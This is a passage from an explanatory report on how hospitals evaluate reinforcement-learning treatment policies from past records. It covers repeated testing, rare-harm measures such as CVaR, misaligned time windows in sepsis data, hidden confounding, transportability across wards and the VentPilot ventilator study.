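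 That margin is less reassuring for a t-interval or bootstrap, whose error rates can already be close to 5% before any reuse.

#### Repeated tests in a published workflow

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, propose a workflow of repeated tests. In each round, it requests new records, adds some to the training set and uses the rest to compute a bootstrapped 95% lower bound on the learned policy's value. It stops when this bound exceeds the behaviour policy's value. In the mountain-car task, each of up to ten rounds used 20 new episodes for training and 280 for testing. For one learning algorithm, two of the three estimators detected an improvement by the fourth round.

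Abdelwahed and colleagues use new test records each time to avoid the multiple-testing problem. This prevents the policy from adapting to the test set, but each test is still another chance of a false pass. If the policy stays just below the required level and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false pass in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The paper's appendix notes that the guarantee applies to each round separately and suggests relying on it only for the last round. But the workflow stops as soon as a policy passes, so a round is often the last one because its policy passed. The 5% error rate does not apply to a round selected this way. Dividing the 5% among the planned rounds would fix this.

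Their sepsis study evaluated the policy 20 times during training on the same test set, which held 30% of the 19,418 patients, because it could not use new records each time. They note in a footnote that this creates a multiple-testing problem and that the test set was too small to divide. If the errors were independent, the false-pass rate over 20 tests would be 64%, as in the first example. The true rate is probably lower because successive versions of one policy are similar, but nobody measured it.

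The study also used three estimators. The lower bound from weighted importance sampling did not show an improvement over the clinicians, and the model-based one did not reflect the policy's progress. The weighted doubly robust bound was more favourable. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that this estimator may be better for sepsis, but a hospital that chose it after seeing all three results would be making another selection without correcting for it.

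Dividing the test set into 20 parts would have made each standard error about 4.5 times as large. Reusing the whole set and testing each version at the 0.25% significance level would have made the margin only 1.7 times as wide. For this reuse to be valid, someone other than the developers would have to hold the test records and report only whether each version passed.

### Whether there are enough records

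Safety-critical fields often have few records, but holding out most of them for the test makes it only slightly less precise than a test on all of them. Using four fifths of the records increases the standard error by 12%. Suppose a policy is truly 10 points better than current practice and its standard error on all the records would be 7 points. If no selection had taken place, it would pass a test on all the records 41% of the time. It passes a test on four fifths of them 36% of the time.

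The larger loss is in choosing the candidate. Suppose the true values of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimates from the full records again have independent errors with a standard error of 7 points.

| Share of records used for choosing | Average advantage of the chosen candidate over the average candidate | Chance that a policy 10 points better than current practice passes |
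|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 36% |
| 50% | 13 points | 26% |
| 80% | 15 points | 16% |

A hospital therefore has to balance finding a better candidate against having enough evidence to show that it works well. The calculation also leaves out the records needed to train the candidates. With a few hundred patients, a fifth of the records may include almost no one with a rare complication, and no selection method can then find a policy that treats it well.

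The objection is strongest when overlap is good and the only problem is a shortage of records. Applying a Bonferroni correction to tests on the full records is then a reasonable alternative if there are only a few candidates and the hospital fixed all of them without using those records. Training the candidates on the same records would violate this condition, because the correction accounts for choosing among the listed policies but not for the search that produced the list.

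When overlap is poor, holding out records accounts for only a small part of the data shortage. In the three-decision example, reserving a fifth of the records for the search raises the total needed for the t-interval from about 160,000 to 200,000. A hospital with 1,000 records could not certify the policy with or without the split, so "no solution found" is the correct result.

That answer does harm if the policy would have saved lives. The hospital can reduce this harm by searching for a policy in other records, or by considering fewer candidates that stay closer to what its doctors already do. Lee and colleagues took the first approach, choosing their diuretic policy on earlier admissions. Using the test records to choose the policy would produce more passes, but in the example with 20 equally good candidates, every one of those passes would be false.

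## Average outcomes and rare harm

A policy's value is an average over patients. The third premise of the deployment argument is that this average captures the harm that matters. That premise can be false even if the hospital knows the value exactly.

Suppose a hospital scores each patient's recovery from 0 to 100. Patients who recover well score 80, those who recover slowly score 60, and those who die or are left permanently disabled score 0. Under a steady policy, 80% of patients recover well and 20% recover slowly. Under a risky policy, 95% recover well and 5% die or are disabled. Both policies have a value, or average score, of 76. With unlimited records, the confidence interval for each policy's value would shrink to 76. Both would then pass a safety test against a current practice with a value of 70, even though only the risky policy leaves patients dead or disabled.

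When the return has only two possible values, a policy with a higher average return can't cause the worse outcome more often. For example, if survival is worth +100 and death −100, with no discounting, a policy's value determines its death rate, though not which patients die. When the return combines outcomes of different severity, a policy can have a higher average return and still cause the most severe outcomes more often.

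### Measures of bad outcomes

Several measures describe the spread of returns or their lower end:

- The variance of returns is their average squared distance from the mean. It describes differences between patients, unlike the variance of an estimate, which describes differences between data sets.
- The α-quantile is the smallest return q such that at least a share α of patients have a return of q or less.
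- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return of the worst-off share α of patients.
- A limit on harm caps the share of patients who suffer a specified event, such as death or disability.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, write CVaR in terms of the α-quantile q and the average shortfall below it:

CVaR = q − E[max(0, q − G)] / α

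| Measure | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 76 | 76 |
| Variance | 64 | 304 |
| 10% quantile | 60 | 80 |
| 5% quantile | 60 | 0 |
| 25% CVaR | 64 | 64 |
| 10% CVaR | 60 | 40 |
| 5% CVaR | 60 | 0 |
| Share dead or disabled | 0% | 5% |

Some of these measures are no better than the value at detecting the rare harm. The 10% quantile is higher for the risky policy because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. The 25% CVaR is the same for both policies. Bourigault and colleagues explain that if the share of patients who fall short of the best return is smaller than α, the worst-off share α includes all of them, so CVaR depends only on the mean. The hospital therefore has to consider how often the harm occurs when choosing α. Variance does distinguish the policies, but it would also penalise a policy that did unusually well for a few patients.

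A limit on harm is the easiest to test. If each patient counts as 1 for avoiding the event and 0 otherwise, the average is the share who avoid it, and the bounds on a mean apply directly. A hospital can require a policy to pass both this test and the one on value, each at the 5% level. It doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because a policy that breaks either limit would pass that limit's test at most 5% of the time, and so would pass both at most 5% of the time.

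Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* that researchers also turn such limits into a weighted sum of the value and a risk measure. Unlike a separate limit, the sum lets a large enough gain in value make up for extra risk.

### Estimating the whole distribution

Importance sampling, as described earlier, gives the right average return but not the right spread. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) illustrates this with two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time. The target policy always chooses the first, so its returns are always 1 and their variance is 0. The behaviour policy's reweighted returns are 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so their variance is 1.

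They use the identity Var(G) = E[G²] − E[G]². They estimate the first term by averaging WᵢGᵢ². For the second, they estimate E[G] separately from each half of the records and multiply the two estimates, because squaring a single estimate would add its own random error. The resulting variance estimate is unbiased but can be negative. In simulations that included diabetes treatment, intervals that hold for any distribution were reliable but could be very wide. Bootstrapped intervals were narrower but could fail more often than the stated 5%.

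*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* takes a more general approach, estimating the whole distribution of returns first. Let F(x) be the share of patients whose return under the target policy would be x or less. Chandak and colleagues estimate it by adding the weights of the records with such returns:

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ × 1[Gᵢ ≤ x]

where 1[Gᵢ ≤ x] is 1 if the return is at most x and 0 otherwise. This is unbiased for every x, though it can exceed 1. An analyst can then calculate the variance, any quantile or CVaR from the estimated curve. Those results can be biased even though the curve is not. The bounds, however, have guaranteed coverage:

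1. Choose a few returns as key points, using 5% of the records.
2. On the other records, compute a confidence interval for F at each key point, dividing the permitted error rate among them.
3. Join the intervals into a band, using the fact that F can never fall as x increases.
4. Find the curve within the band that gives the lowest value of the chosen measure. That value is the lower bound.

Suppose the only possible returns are 0 and 80, and the band puts the share of patients with a return of 0 between 3% and 8%. The policy's value is then between 73.6 and 77.6, and its 10% CVaR is between 16 and 56. Both ranges are correct whenever the band is, so the analyst can compute any number of measures from the band without further correction.

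Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, an online recommender and a partially observable grid world. The bounds on the mean were competitive with those of Thomas and colleagues. The bounds on variance could need a tenth as many records as the earlier variance method, which squares an estimate that already contains large weights. Variance and CVaR required more records than the median. When users' interests changed quickly in the recommender, bounds that ignored the change could be badly wrong.

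These tests had much better overlap than a hospital could expect. In most of them, the behaviour policy mixed the target policy with random choice and gave the target policy at least half the weight, so the ratio for a single decision was below 2. In the tests with changing interests, the behaviour policy chose among five items at random, so the ratio could be as high as 5, compared with 10 in the three-decision example. The guarantee also requires known action probabilities, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that estimated ones support only approximate bounds. A lower bound on CVaR also requires a known worst possible return, because the band always allows for some patients having that return.

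### Why rare harm requires more overlap

A gap in the records can leave the tail unknown even when it hardly affects the value. Suppose 1% of patients under a new policy would end up in situations absent from the records, and returns range from 0 to 100. Their outcomes can change the value by at most 1 point, but can change the 10% CVaR by up to 10 points and the 1% CVaR by up to 100. The missing situations may well be the dangerous ones, since doctors try to avoid them.

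Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for returns between 0 and D. If the estimate of F is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the error in the value is at most Dε, but the error in CVaR can be as large as Dε/α, which is ten times as much for the 10% CVaR.

Harmed patients are also a small share of the few records that match the target policy. In the three-decision example, one record in 1,000 matches, and under the risky policy one in 20 of those matches ends in death or disability. The hospital can expect one such record among 20,000. But 37% of data sets that size contain none, and in those the estimated share of harmed patients is zero and the estimated 10% CVaR is 80. Bootstrapping one of these data sets would show no uncertainty about the harm, as it did for mortality earlier.

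With 100,000 records, about 100 would match. Weighted importance sampling would then estimate the risky policy's value with a standard error of about 1.7 points and its 10% CVaR with a standard error of about 17 points. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the value would take 100 times as many records, or 10 million.

A doubly robust estimate of F can reduce this variance. Huang and colleagues developed one for single decisions, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. The estimate still depends on accurate predictions of rare harm, and there are few examples to learn from.

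Researchers with a simulator can also sample the situations that matter most for the tail, which a hospital with a fixed set of records can't do. Bourigault and colleagues sampled this way in a grid world with a cliff and reduced the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76%, compared with running complete episodes using the same amount of simulation.

### One patient's outcome

A confidence interval for a policy's value is a range for the average return across patients. A prediction interval is a range that should contain one future patient's return with a stated probability. With more records, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point, but the prediction interval has to stay wide enough to cover the differences between patients.

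Prediction intervals can still leave out rare harm. Under the risky policy, 95% of patients score exactly 80, so a valid 95% prediction interval could contain only that score. The steady policy would need an interval from 60 to 80, so it would look less predictable. An interval is guaranteed to include the deaths only if it covers more than 95% of patients.

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs prediction intervals for problems with one decision per person. Earlier methods guarantee coverage only on average over data sets, so an 80% interval could cover 90% of patients in half of all data sets and 70% of patients in the other half. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") interval covers at least 80% of future patients in, say, 90% of data sets.

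The method first keeps each record with a probability proportional to its importance weight, so that the kept records resemble a sample collected under the target policy. It uses some of the kept records to predict a range of outcomes for each kind of patient, then widens the ranges until few enough outcomes in the rest fall outside them. If the widening step uses 100 outcomes, an 80% interval at a 90% confidence level allows at most 14 to fall outside. With exactly 80% coverage, 20 would fall outside on average.

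Wan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 2,000 records each and a nominal coverage of 80%. An earlier method generally fell short of 80% because it relied on an outcome model that the experimenters had deliberately misspecified. The new method reached 80% in most runs, and its intervals became only moderately wider when the required confidence rose to 99%. In these simulations, the target policy's actions had the same mean as the behaviour policy's, which made overlap easy.

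Poor overlap increases the number of patients needed because the method discards records. If clinicians chose the target policy's action 10% of the time, it keeps one record in ten. A 99% interval at 95% confidence requires at least 299 of the kept records for the widening step alone, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. With fewer, the interval is infinitely wide. If half of the kept records go to that step, the hospital needs about 6,000 patients for a single decision. Using estimated action probabilities weakens the guarantee further, by an amount that depends on the average error in the weights.

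Even a valid 99% interval may cover fewer than 99% of outcomes for some kinds of patient, because the 1% of patients whose outcomes fall outside it could all have the same uncommon condition.

### Whether a better reward is enough

One reply is that the hospital chose the wrong scores. The two policies had equal values because a score of 0 made one death or disability as bad as four slow recoveries. If the hospital considers the risky policy worse, it should give death and disability a lower score. At −400, one death or disability is as bad as 24 slow recoveries, and the risky policy's value falls from 76 to 56 while the steady policy's stays at 76. If the scores express exactly how bad each outcome is, policies with equal values are equally good, and the hospital doesn't need a separate measure of risk.

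This is a good argument about what to measure, but someone has to choose the −400, which cannot be determined from the records. Clinicians may find it easier to agree that no more than 1% of patients should suffer a given injury than to agree on how many slow recoveries would be as bad as that injury. They may also object to any such trade, but in a mean, enough small benefits can always outweigh a severe harm.

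A larger penalty adds no evidence. With the same 100 matching records, it raises the standard error of the risky policy's value from about 1.7 points to 10.5. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas point out that common confidence intervals widen in proportion to the range of possible returns. If no harmed patient's record matches the target policy, the weighted estimate is 80 regardless of the penalty.

Setting a separate limit on harm avoids having to choose a penalty, but it requires the same kind of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a policy harms fewer than 1% of patients, the hospital needs at least 299 matching records, none from a harmed patient. In the three-decision example, finding that many matches would take about 299,000 records, more than 15 times the size of the sepsis cohort. A policy that harms 0.5% of patients would pass this test only 22% of the time.

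## Faults in the records that no interval shows

The intervals and tests described so far account for sampling error but not for errors in the records. If the software matches treatments to the wrong blood-pressure readings, it will do the same for every new patient, and more records will only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

As explained earlier, an estimate's error consists of sampling error and a gap, V∞ − V, that would remain even with unlimited records. In the earlier example, the gap arose because the regression could not represent the truth, but faulty records can cause one even when the regression is perfect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes the claim that the data support a precise estimate under an assumed model from the claim that the model is strong enough to recover what would happen if someone used the policy. A confidence interval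 supports only the first claim. The second falls under the last premise of the deployment argument, that the records describe the decisions correctly and deployment will resemble them.

### Treatments paired with later measurements

Hospital staff take measurements and give treatments at irregular times, so analysts usually divide each stay into windows of equal length, often four hours, and summarise each window with figures such as the average blood pressure and the total dose. Many then pair the summary of the measurements with the treatment from the same window, as if a clinician had chosen the treatment after seeing that summary. But nobody can calculate the summary until the window ends, and by then the treatment may have changed it.

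Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo studied this misalignment in npj Digital Medicine. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment that they examined, including their own earlier work.

A small example shows how the fault can make a useful drug look harmful. Every patient starts a window with low blood pressure, and doctors give a random half of them a vasopressor. Blood pressure recovers in 80% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones. Recovery greatly improves survival, but the drug's side effects lower survival by 4 percentage points whether or not blood pressure recovers.

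| Blood pressure at the end of the window | Treated patients | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 40% of all patients, 86% survive | 15% of all patients, 90% survive |
| Still low | 10% of all patients, 46% survive | 35% of all patients, 50% survive |

Overall, 78% of treated patients and 62% of untreated patients survive, and 70% of all patients survive under current practice. A policy of never giving the drug would therefore lead to eight more deaths per hundred patients.

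In the misaligned records, the blood pressure at the end of the window appears as the condition in which the doctor made the decision. Untreated patients do better in both rows, so the drug looks harmful. The estimated survival rate under the policy of never treating is

0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 50% = 72%

The drug's benefit appears to be part of the patients' starting condition, so the estimate for a policy that never uses the drug includes that benefit. The next table shows what happens if the hospital requires a 95% lower bound above 70%.

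| Records | Typical lower bound | Harmful policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.9% | 27% of data sets |
| 10,000 | 71.0% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 71.7% | practically 100% |

Collecting more records eventually stopped the harmful policy from passing in the earlier mortality example, but here it makes a pass almost certain. Importance sampling gives the same 72% because the analyst estimates the doctors' probabilities from the same misaligned pairs. Testing on held-out patients does not help if the same software prepared their records. Tang told Emory University that the inflated results look great on paper but will fail in practice.

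The correction is to pair each window's measurements with the treatment given in the next window, so that the treatment follows the measurements the clinician could have seen. Sun and Tang (2025) formalize this in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. If window k runs from time tₖ to tₖ₊₁, the patient's condition sₖ uses measurements up to tₖ₊₁, and the action aₖ is the treatment given between tₖ₊₁ and tₖ₊₂. In the example, every patient had low blood pressure in the preceding window, so the corrected comparison is simply between 78% and 62%.

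Emory University reports that the sepsis policies learned from misaligned records would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy learned from these records did not change mortality, while correcting the alignment led to an 8–10% fall. The university does not say whether that fall is relative or in percentage points. These results suggest that misalignment usually keeps a policy from reducing deaths rather than causing more of them, although a simulation cannot establish how real patients would respond.

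### What fixed windows hide

Moving the treatment back by one step can create a different error. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. When a clinician changed the insulin rate after a glucose reading outside the normal range, the median delay was 14 minutes for high readings and 8 minutes for low ones.

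With delays this short, the reading and the response usually fall in the same window. The corrected alignment then pairs the insulin change with glucose levels from the window before, so the reading that prompted the change appears to be its result. This reversed cause and effect in over 70% of pairs, and more often with longer windows. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures, since two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window 77% of the time and a four-hour window 94% of the time if window boundaries fall at random.

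An analyst who uses fixed windows must therefore pair each treatment with measurements either from the same window, which the treatment may already have affected, or from the previous window, which may omit the reason for giving it. Shorter windows reduce the second problem, but even one hour is long compared with a 14-minute response.

Averaging also hides dangerous events. If a patient's glucose is 3.0 mmol/L for half an hour and 7.0 for the rest of a four-hour window, the average is 6.5, which is normal. The low-glucose episode disappears, along with any evidence about which dose caused it. Averaging likewise turns several insulin changes in one window into a single dose that nobody chose.

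To find out how much this matters, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials. Their version had 30 virtual patients, with 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A policy trained inside the simulator stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. It set the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours and produced ten million recorded ten-minute steps.

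They prepared four versions of these records: one with the original decision times, one with a separate decision every ten minutes ("interpolated"), and two averaged over two-hour and four-hour windows ("binned"). They trained policies on each version with behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL, another algorithm that discourages unfamiliar actions. Each combination of version and algorithm had 50 training runs. They then ran the policies on the test patients and compared the true returns with estimates from FQE.

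CQL and IQL policies trained on the original times clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, with returns up to 60% lower than those of policies trained on the original times. On binned records, FQE predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times for policies that only matched the clinician or did worse. Its estimates for the CQL and IQL policies were reasonably accurate on the original and interpolated records.

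Sampling error probably doesn't explain mistakes this large. Grouping ten million ten-minute steps into four-hour steps still leaves about 400,000, more than the whole sepsis cohort provides. The estimates also used starting conditions from the six test patients, so the problem did not appear because those patients were unfamiliar. Frost and colleagues think the learning algorithms found actions that looked good only in the binned records, and FQE then evaluated the policies on those same records.

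Most policies learned from the interpolated records were also disappointing, but FQE was accurate enough on those records to show it. A two-hour infusion appears in them as twelve separate decisions, so training assumes that the policy can change the dose every ten minutes. In use, it may have to wait two hours. The safety test can at least stop such a policy if the estimate is accurate.

The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator has few measurements, which may make the loss from averaging more serious, and that its decision times do not depend on the patient's condition. Real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), adds that the clinical tests used continuous doses and that FQE was the only OPE method.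 Many sepsis studies use dose levels and importance sampling, so the factor of 1.5 to 3 may not apply to them.

Their proposed remedy is to keep the actual decision times. If Δ is the time until the next decision, the regression target for FQE becomes

r + γ^Δ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r includes all the rewards collected, and discounted, during that time. This is hardly more complicated than the usual formula, but few researchers use it. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 health-care studies and found that 43 had resampled their data into fixed intervals. Only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

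### The length of the window

Most sepsis studies took their four-hour window from the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only that length. To see how much window length matters, they prepared the records of the same 18,377 intensive-care stays with windows of one, two, four and eight hours, using the corrected alignment each time. They then trained and evaluated policies in the same way for every length.

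Shorter windows describe the patient's course in more detail, but they add decisions, which makes the importance weights more uneven. An 80-hour stay has ten decisions with eight-hour windows and 80 with one-hour windows.

The table gives results for policies tested with the window length used to train them. Survival counts as 100 and death as 0. The clinicians' value is 94.1. The test set had about 2,750 patients. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

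| Window | Weighted importance sampling | Effective sample size | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 | 94.4 (94.7 to 94.9) |
| 2 hours | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) | 81 | 95.4 (95.0 to 95.3) |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 | 95.3 (95.4 to 95.7) |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) | 306 | 96.7 (96.5 to 96.9) |

Weighted importance sampling ranks the one-hour policy best and the eight-hour policy worst, while FQE ranks them the opposite way. All the importance-sampling intervals include the clinicians' value, so none of these policies would pass a safety test based on them. All the FQE intervals lie above that value, but they are less than half a point wide, and three of the four do not contain the FQE estimate they accompany. Whatever the cause, intervals this narrow do not reflect the disagreement between the two methods or the effect of the window length.

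Sun and Tang also tested policies on records with other window lengths, by repeating or combining doses. They conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour windows performed best and most consistently overall. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they chose a separate policy for each pairing of training and test windows, so the results do not show how any one policy performs across window lengths. They also set the minimum effective sample sizes by hand, and nobody knows the policies' true values. They note that the learned policies choose substantially different treatments from the clinicians, which may limit the policies' clinical use.

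The study gives a better reason to treat the window length as one of the evaluation's settings, which a hospital should fix before it sees any estimates.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Even records with perfect timing can omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, a problem called hidden confounding. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians use what they see at the bedside and learn in conversation, much of which is never recorded. They also give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore delay the first antibiotics. A review of AI for sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, says that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding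 "is rarely true".

Namkoong and colleagues use a simple model to show how badly this can distort OPE. In medical terms, half of a hospital's patients are robust and will survive, and the other half are frail and will die, whether or not they are treated. Doctors can tell the groups apart, but nobody records which group a patient is in. At each decision, doctors treat robust patients two-thirds of the time and frail patients one-third of the time.

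Under any policy, including always treating, 50% of patients would survive. But with one decision, two-thirds of the treated patients are robust, so the estimate for always treating is 67%. With three decisions, a robust patient is treated every time with probability 8/27 and a frail patient with probability 1/27, so eight out of nine patients treated all three times are robust and the estimate rises to 89%. The table also includes a case in which the doctors' choices depend much less on the hidden difference.

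| Decisions | Estimate if doctors treat 67% of robust and 33% of frail patients | Estimate if doctors treat 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 89% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% |
| 13 | 99.99% | 93% |

These are importance-sampling estimates with unlimited records, where the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices take each patient's earlier treatments into account. FQE gives the same answers if its description of the patient includes those treatments. Otherwise, it gives the one-decision answer for stays of any length. The true survival rate is 50% in every row.

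The usual warning signs are also absent. With three decisions and the stronger preference, one record in six matches the policy, so overlap is good. From 1,000 records, the 95% lower bound on survival would typically be about 85%, and from a million it would be 88.8%. Even a harmful treatment could appear to improve survival. If treatment at all three decisions killed a fifth of the robust patients who received it, survival would be 40% under the policy and 47% under current practice, but the estimate for the policy would be 71%.

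### Widening the interval for a hidden cause

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. It begins with an assumed limit on how much the cause could have influenced the doctors. Namkoong and colleagues express this limit as a number Γ. For any recorded situation s, any two actions a and a′, and any two values u and u′ of the hidden cause, they assume

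[b(a|s,u) / b(a′|s,u)] ÷ [b(a|s,u′) / b(a′|s,u′)] ≤ Γ

The hidden cause can multiply the odds of choosing one treatment over another by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example with the stronger preference, the odds of treatment are 2 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 2 for frail ones, so Γ is 4.

With a single decision, the hospital can calculate the resulting range by hand:

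1. Half of the patients received treatment, and 67% of them survived, which is odds of 2 to 1.
2. Without hidden confounding, the untreated half would have had the same survival rate if treated. With Γ = 4, their odds of survival could be up to four times lower or higher, from 1 to 2 up to 8 to 1. That is a survival rate between 33% and 89%.
3. Averaging the two halves gives a range from 50% to 78% for the policy of always treating.

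The true rate of 50% is at the bottom of the range. The range does not account for sampling error, so the hospital has to subtract a further margin from the lower end.

| Assumed Γ | Range with unlimited records | 95% lower bound, 1,000 records | 95% lower bound, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63.2% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 58% to 73% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| 4 | 50% to 78% | 46.4% | 49.6% |

More records reduce the margin for sampling error but don't change the range in the second column. If current practice has a survival rate of 50%, the policy passes with Γ = 2 and fails with Γ = 4. The conclusion changes at a value of Γ called the design sensitivity, which is 4 here with unlimited records and just under 3 with 1,000.

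The range depends heavily on how the analyst computes it. When returns are never negative, a simple way to get a lower limit is to divide the whole importance-sampling estimate by Γ. With Γ = 4, this gives a valid but far too cautious limit of 17% instead of 50%. Namkoong and colleagues developed a regression method that gives tighter limits when the hidden cause affects only one decision in a sequence, at a known step.

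They tested it on a sepsis simulator in which a hidden cause influenced whether patients received antibiotics on arrival. The true Γ was 5. They compared a policy that always gave antibiotics at the first decision with one that never did, and both acted optimally afterwards. The policy with antibiotics was better. The new method's ranges for the two policies did not overlap until Γ reached 5.6, so an analyst who assumed the correct value would still have chosen the better policy. The simple method's ranges already overlapped at a Γ of 1.75.

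The result depends on the hidden cause affecting only the first decision. This is plausible if staff make a quick judgement on arrival and then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. It is much less so when clinicians adjust fluids and vasopressors over several days, because they keep looking at the patient. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that OPE is almost always unreliable when hidden causes affect every decision, even with a limit on their influence. They also found estimation difficult beyond ten steps because overlap became poor.

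Other methods do allow for hidden causes at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes one that adds a CVaR-based penalty to the Bellman equation, subtracting the worst effect that the assumed amount of confounding could have. These effects accumulate, so the limits can still become very wide over a long stay.

Choosing Γ is the difficult part. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who made the decisions. An analyst can also remove an important recorded measurement, such as blood pressure, and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, but an unrecorded cause could be stronger than any recorded one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which learns policies under a similar limit, calls the choice "an important yet unresolved issue".

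Steier suggests trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more informative data when it is wide. That is sensible if Γ is realistic, but an analyst can make any range narrow by assuming a small enough Γ. A hospital should therefore agree on a plausible Γ before seeing the results, and also report the design sensitivity. A clinician who thinks bedside impressions could triple the odds of treatment can then see that a design sensitivity of 2 is too low.

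### Another ward or a later year

An estimate that is correct for one ward can be wrong for another. Doctors make many important decisions about sepsis in the emergency department, but researchers have mostly trained policies on intensive-care records. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be used at this earlier stage and found that the measurements it needs were often missing for emergency patients.

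Missing measurements can turn a good policy into a harmful one even if the patients and the treatment's effects stay the same. Suppose 40% of intensive-care patients have high lactate, a sign that their tissues lack oxygen, and that 80% of them survive with a certain treatment and 50% without it. The other patients do not need the treatment, and 95% of them survive. Under a policy that treats everyone with high lactate, 89% of all patients survive, compared with 85.4% under doctors who treat 70% of those with high lactate.

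Suppose half of the lactate results in the emergency department are missing and the software fills each gap with a normal value. The policy then treats only half of the patients with high lactate, and its survival rate falls to 83%. Emergency doctors who still recognised and treated 70% of these patients from other signs would do better, at 85.4%. The intensive-care estimate of 89% was correct and its interval may have been valid, but both apply to a policy with complete information.

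Differences between wards are easier to handle when only the mix of patients changes. If 60% of the new ward's patients had high lactate and the results were always available, the analyst could use the old records to recalculate the survival rates as 86% for the policy and 80.6% for the doctors. But if emergency patients respond differently to the treatment, for example because they are at an earlier stage of the illness, the analyst cannot estimate how differently from intensive-care records.

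Current practice, the standard that the policy has to beat, can also change over time. Suppose that after the records were made, the intensive-care ward adopted a protocol under which doctors treat 95% of patients with high lactate. Their survival rate would rise to 88.4%, and the policy's advantage would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.6. If the hospital still compared the policy with the old figure of 85.4%, it would approve a policy that now improves survival very little, and any side effects missing from the calculation could make the policy worse than the doctors. The hospital therefore needs recent records from the ward that will use the policy, with missing values handled as they will be when the policy is in use.

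Testing on a second hospital's records, as the AI Clinician's developers did, can reveal some of these differences but may miss a fault in how the records were prepared. In the vasopressor example, if the same software misaligned the times in both hospitals' records, and the two groups of patients responded alike, both sets of records would give an estimate of 72% for a policy with a true survival rate of 62%. To find that fault, someone has to compare the prepared records with the original times at which staff took each measurement and gave each dose.

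## Evidence gathered before deployment

A policy can pass every test on past records without having been used to treat a patient. A hospital can then gather more evidence in steps, in order of increasing risk to patients: simulation, expert review, running the policy silently alongside current practice, a small supervised pilot and a randomised trial. Recent results for VentPilot, a policy that recommends mechanical ventilator settings, illustrate why a hospital would need these steps.

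### Two favourable results for VentPilot

A team from Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) summarises the study. The developers trained the policy on recorded care using offline reinforcement learning and built in the preferences of intensive-care doctors. The study covered 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for internal validation in Seoul and 1,011 for external validation at the Mayo Clinic.

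Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are the days within a set period, often 28 or 30 days, on which a patient is alive and does not need an invasive ventilator. The comparison used weights to adjust for measured differences between patients, but doctors had chosen all of the treatment without VentPilot's guidance.

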